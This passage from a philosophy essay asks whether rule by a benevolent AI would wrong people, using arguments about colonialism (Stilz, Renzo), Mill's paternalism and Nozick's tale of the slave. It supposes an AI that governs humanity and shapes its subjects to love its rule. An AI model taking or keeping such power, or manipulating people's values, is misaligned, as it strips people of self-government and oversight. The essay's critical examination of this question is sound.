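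If Tubert and Tiehen are right that the machine could choose its own values, nobody could promise the townspeople that their ruler would stay friendly. There is also something perverse about such a ruler having raised people who could not choose theirs. If they are wrong and the machine's values are fixed, a being that cannot reconsider what matters would have the final say over beings who can.

Losing the ability to make existential choices could make life much worse even for the many people who never make one, because the ability also affects those who don't change their minds. A woman who seriously considers leaving her church and then stays has made its values her own. It would be hard to say this of her neighbour if someone had arranged for him never to consider leaving.

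### Well-run colonial rule

Colonial rule is the best historical test of whether collective self-determination matters in itself, because colonial governments often claimed to rule for their subjects' benefit.

Many colonial governments did not protect their subjects' basic rights. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, describes how officials in King Leopold's Congo held families hostage until the men had collected their quota of rubber. Up to half the inhabitants had died by the time his rule ended. Reformers later tried to make colonial rule more humane. From 1919, the League of Nations required annual reports from the powers that governed certain territories on its behalf, and it publicised abuses. Stilz asks whether a colonial government that did protect its subjects' basic rights would still have wronged them.

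Stilz thinks people have an interest in deciding together how to order their common life, because they are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. She thinks a vote does not always satisfy this interest. France could have given every Algerian an equal vote in Paris, and many Algerians would still have wanted a country of their own. On her associative view, people need to be partners in institutions that they can reasonably affirm. She accepts that an alienated but otherwise well-treated group has a weaker claim to independence than one that is also oppressed.

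Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, compares the most benign colonial government with a benevolent slave master. To explain the interest people have in deciding together, he imagines that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do what he prefers. He gets his way, but the outsider still wrongs him, because he wanted to make the decision together with his wife. In the same way, an AI ruler might wrong a woman even if it adopted exactly the laws she would have voted for.

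Not everyone accepts that there is a separate wrong here. Laura Valentini, whom Renzo criticises, finds the idea intuitively plausible but thinks colonialism was wrong because of the crimes that colonisers typically committed. Chan (2024), in *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, raises two objections to Stilz. The first is that people can affirm immoral things, so affirming something does not make it valuable. The second is that self-government may be valuable only for its results. If so, people would have no grounds to complain about a machine that delivered the same results. Renzo's family example is a good reply, since no outsider, however wise, could give the couple a decision of their own.

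Contentment that the AI has shaped is a harder problem for Stilz than for Renzo. People raised by the AI to love its rule would warmly affirm their institutions. Stilz can insist that they must also be partners in running those institutions, but then the partnership is what matters, and the affirmation adds less than she suggests.

One could also say colonialism was wrong because it set up a hierarchy in which one people treated another as unfit to govern. An AI that belonged to no people and ruled all of them alike would not repeat that wrong. So the comparison with colonialism counts heavily against a machine ruler if people have an interest in making their own institutions, but rather little if the wrong was that Europeans placed themselves above everyone else.

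The history also gives some reason to distrust a ruler's view of who is ready for freedom. Mill worked for the East India Company for most of his adult life. In *On Liberty*, he defends individuality but accepts despotism over people he calls barbarians, as long as it aims at their improvement. He did not think his own countrymen needed such a ruler, but a superintelligence could make the same argument about all humans.

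### Does humanity still govern itself under an autocrat?

Someone could accept everything so far and still think that humanity would stop governing itself under an AI ruler but not under a human autocrat, because however badly the autocrat behaves, a human still makes the decisions. Some writers on AI risk treat this loss as a catastrophe. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* counts any future in which "humans lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny" as an existential risk, even if humans survive.

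If this difference is real for the people who live under the two rulers, the autocrat's subjects must gain something from his being human. In a valley of 5,000 people, he alone governs, and it is hard to see what the other 4,999 gain from belonging to the same species as the man who closed the road. Leopold was also human, which did not comfort the people whose families his officials had taken hostage.

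Another of Nozick's examples, the tale of the slave, shows why a shared species is not enough. The slave begins at the mercy of a brutal master, who gradually becomes kinder. In time the master lets him work in the city and takes only three-sevenths of his wages. Then he hands over his power to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on everything, including what this slave must do. They let him join their discussions. Later they agree to count his vote if they are tied, and in the end they add it to theirs. Nozick asks at what point the man stopped being a slave.

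Nozick wants readers to doubt that a vote makes anyone free. If each of the 10,000 voters tossed a coin, they would tie, leaving one more vote to decide the outcome, about once in 125 ballots. If each were just 52 per cent likely to say yes, they would tie about once in 376,000. Renzo and Stilz have a good answer, which is that a citizen can share in a joint decision without casting the deciding vote. This is the best explanation of how people govern themselves in a democracy, and it implies that the autocrat's subjects do not govern themselves, because they have no part in any joint decision.

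On Renzo's account, a group governs itself only if its members take part in certain ways in making and carrying out its decisions. The human race has no parliament and has never made a decision together. So if one human ruled all the others, neither his subjects nor humanity as a whole would govern themselves through him, because being a member of humanity is not enough to act for it.

It can still seem better to live under a ruler from one's own people. The United States claimed to be governing the Philippines for the happiness of the Filipinos. Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippine Commonwealth, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. His reason was reportedly that Filipinos could always change a Filipino government, however bad it was. That reason would not apply to a Filipino dictator with enough machines to make his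 rule permanent.

A human ruler might understand his subjects better than a machine would, but he could use this understanding to humiliate them as well as to help them. One of the subjects might also become the next autocrat, but this gives each of them only a tiny chance of ruling and no share in government in the meantime. Sparks and Jayaram's society with randomly chosen rulers shows how little such a chance is worth.

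Someone with the loyalty of Williams's resisters might still care that a human mind decides what happens to the species, whether or not this helps the people under its rule. This view is coherent, but the autocrat's subjects would be giving up their own self-determination for the sake of his.

The most practical advantage of human government may be that it keeps people in practice at governing. An autocrat usually needs judges, engineers and tax collectors, who learn how to run a country and might one day do it without him. Mill would have approved of their training, though he thought public life should train everybody. But this advantage depends on how the ruler governs. An AI that left town councils in charge of schools and bridges would keep more people in practice than an autocrat who used machines to run them.
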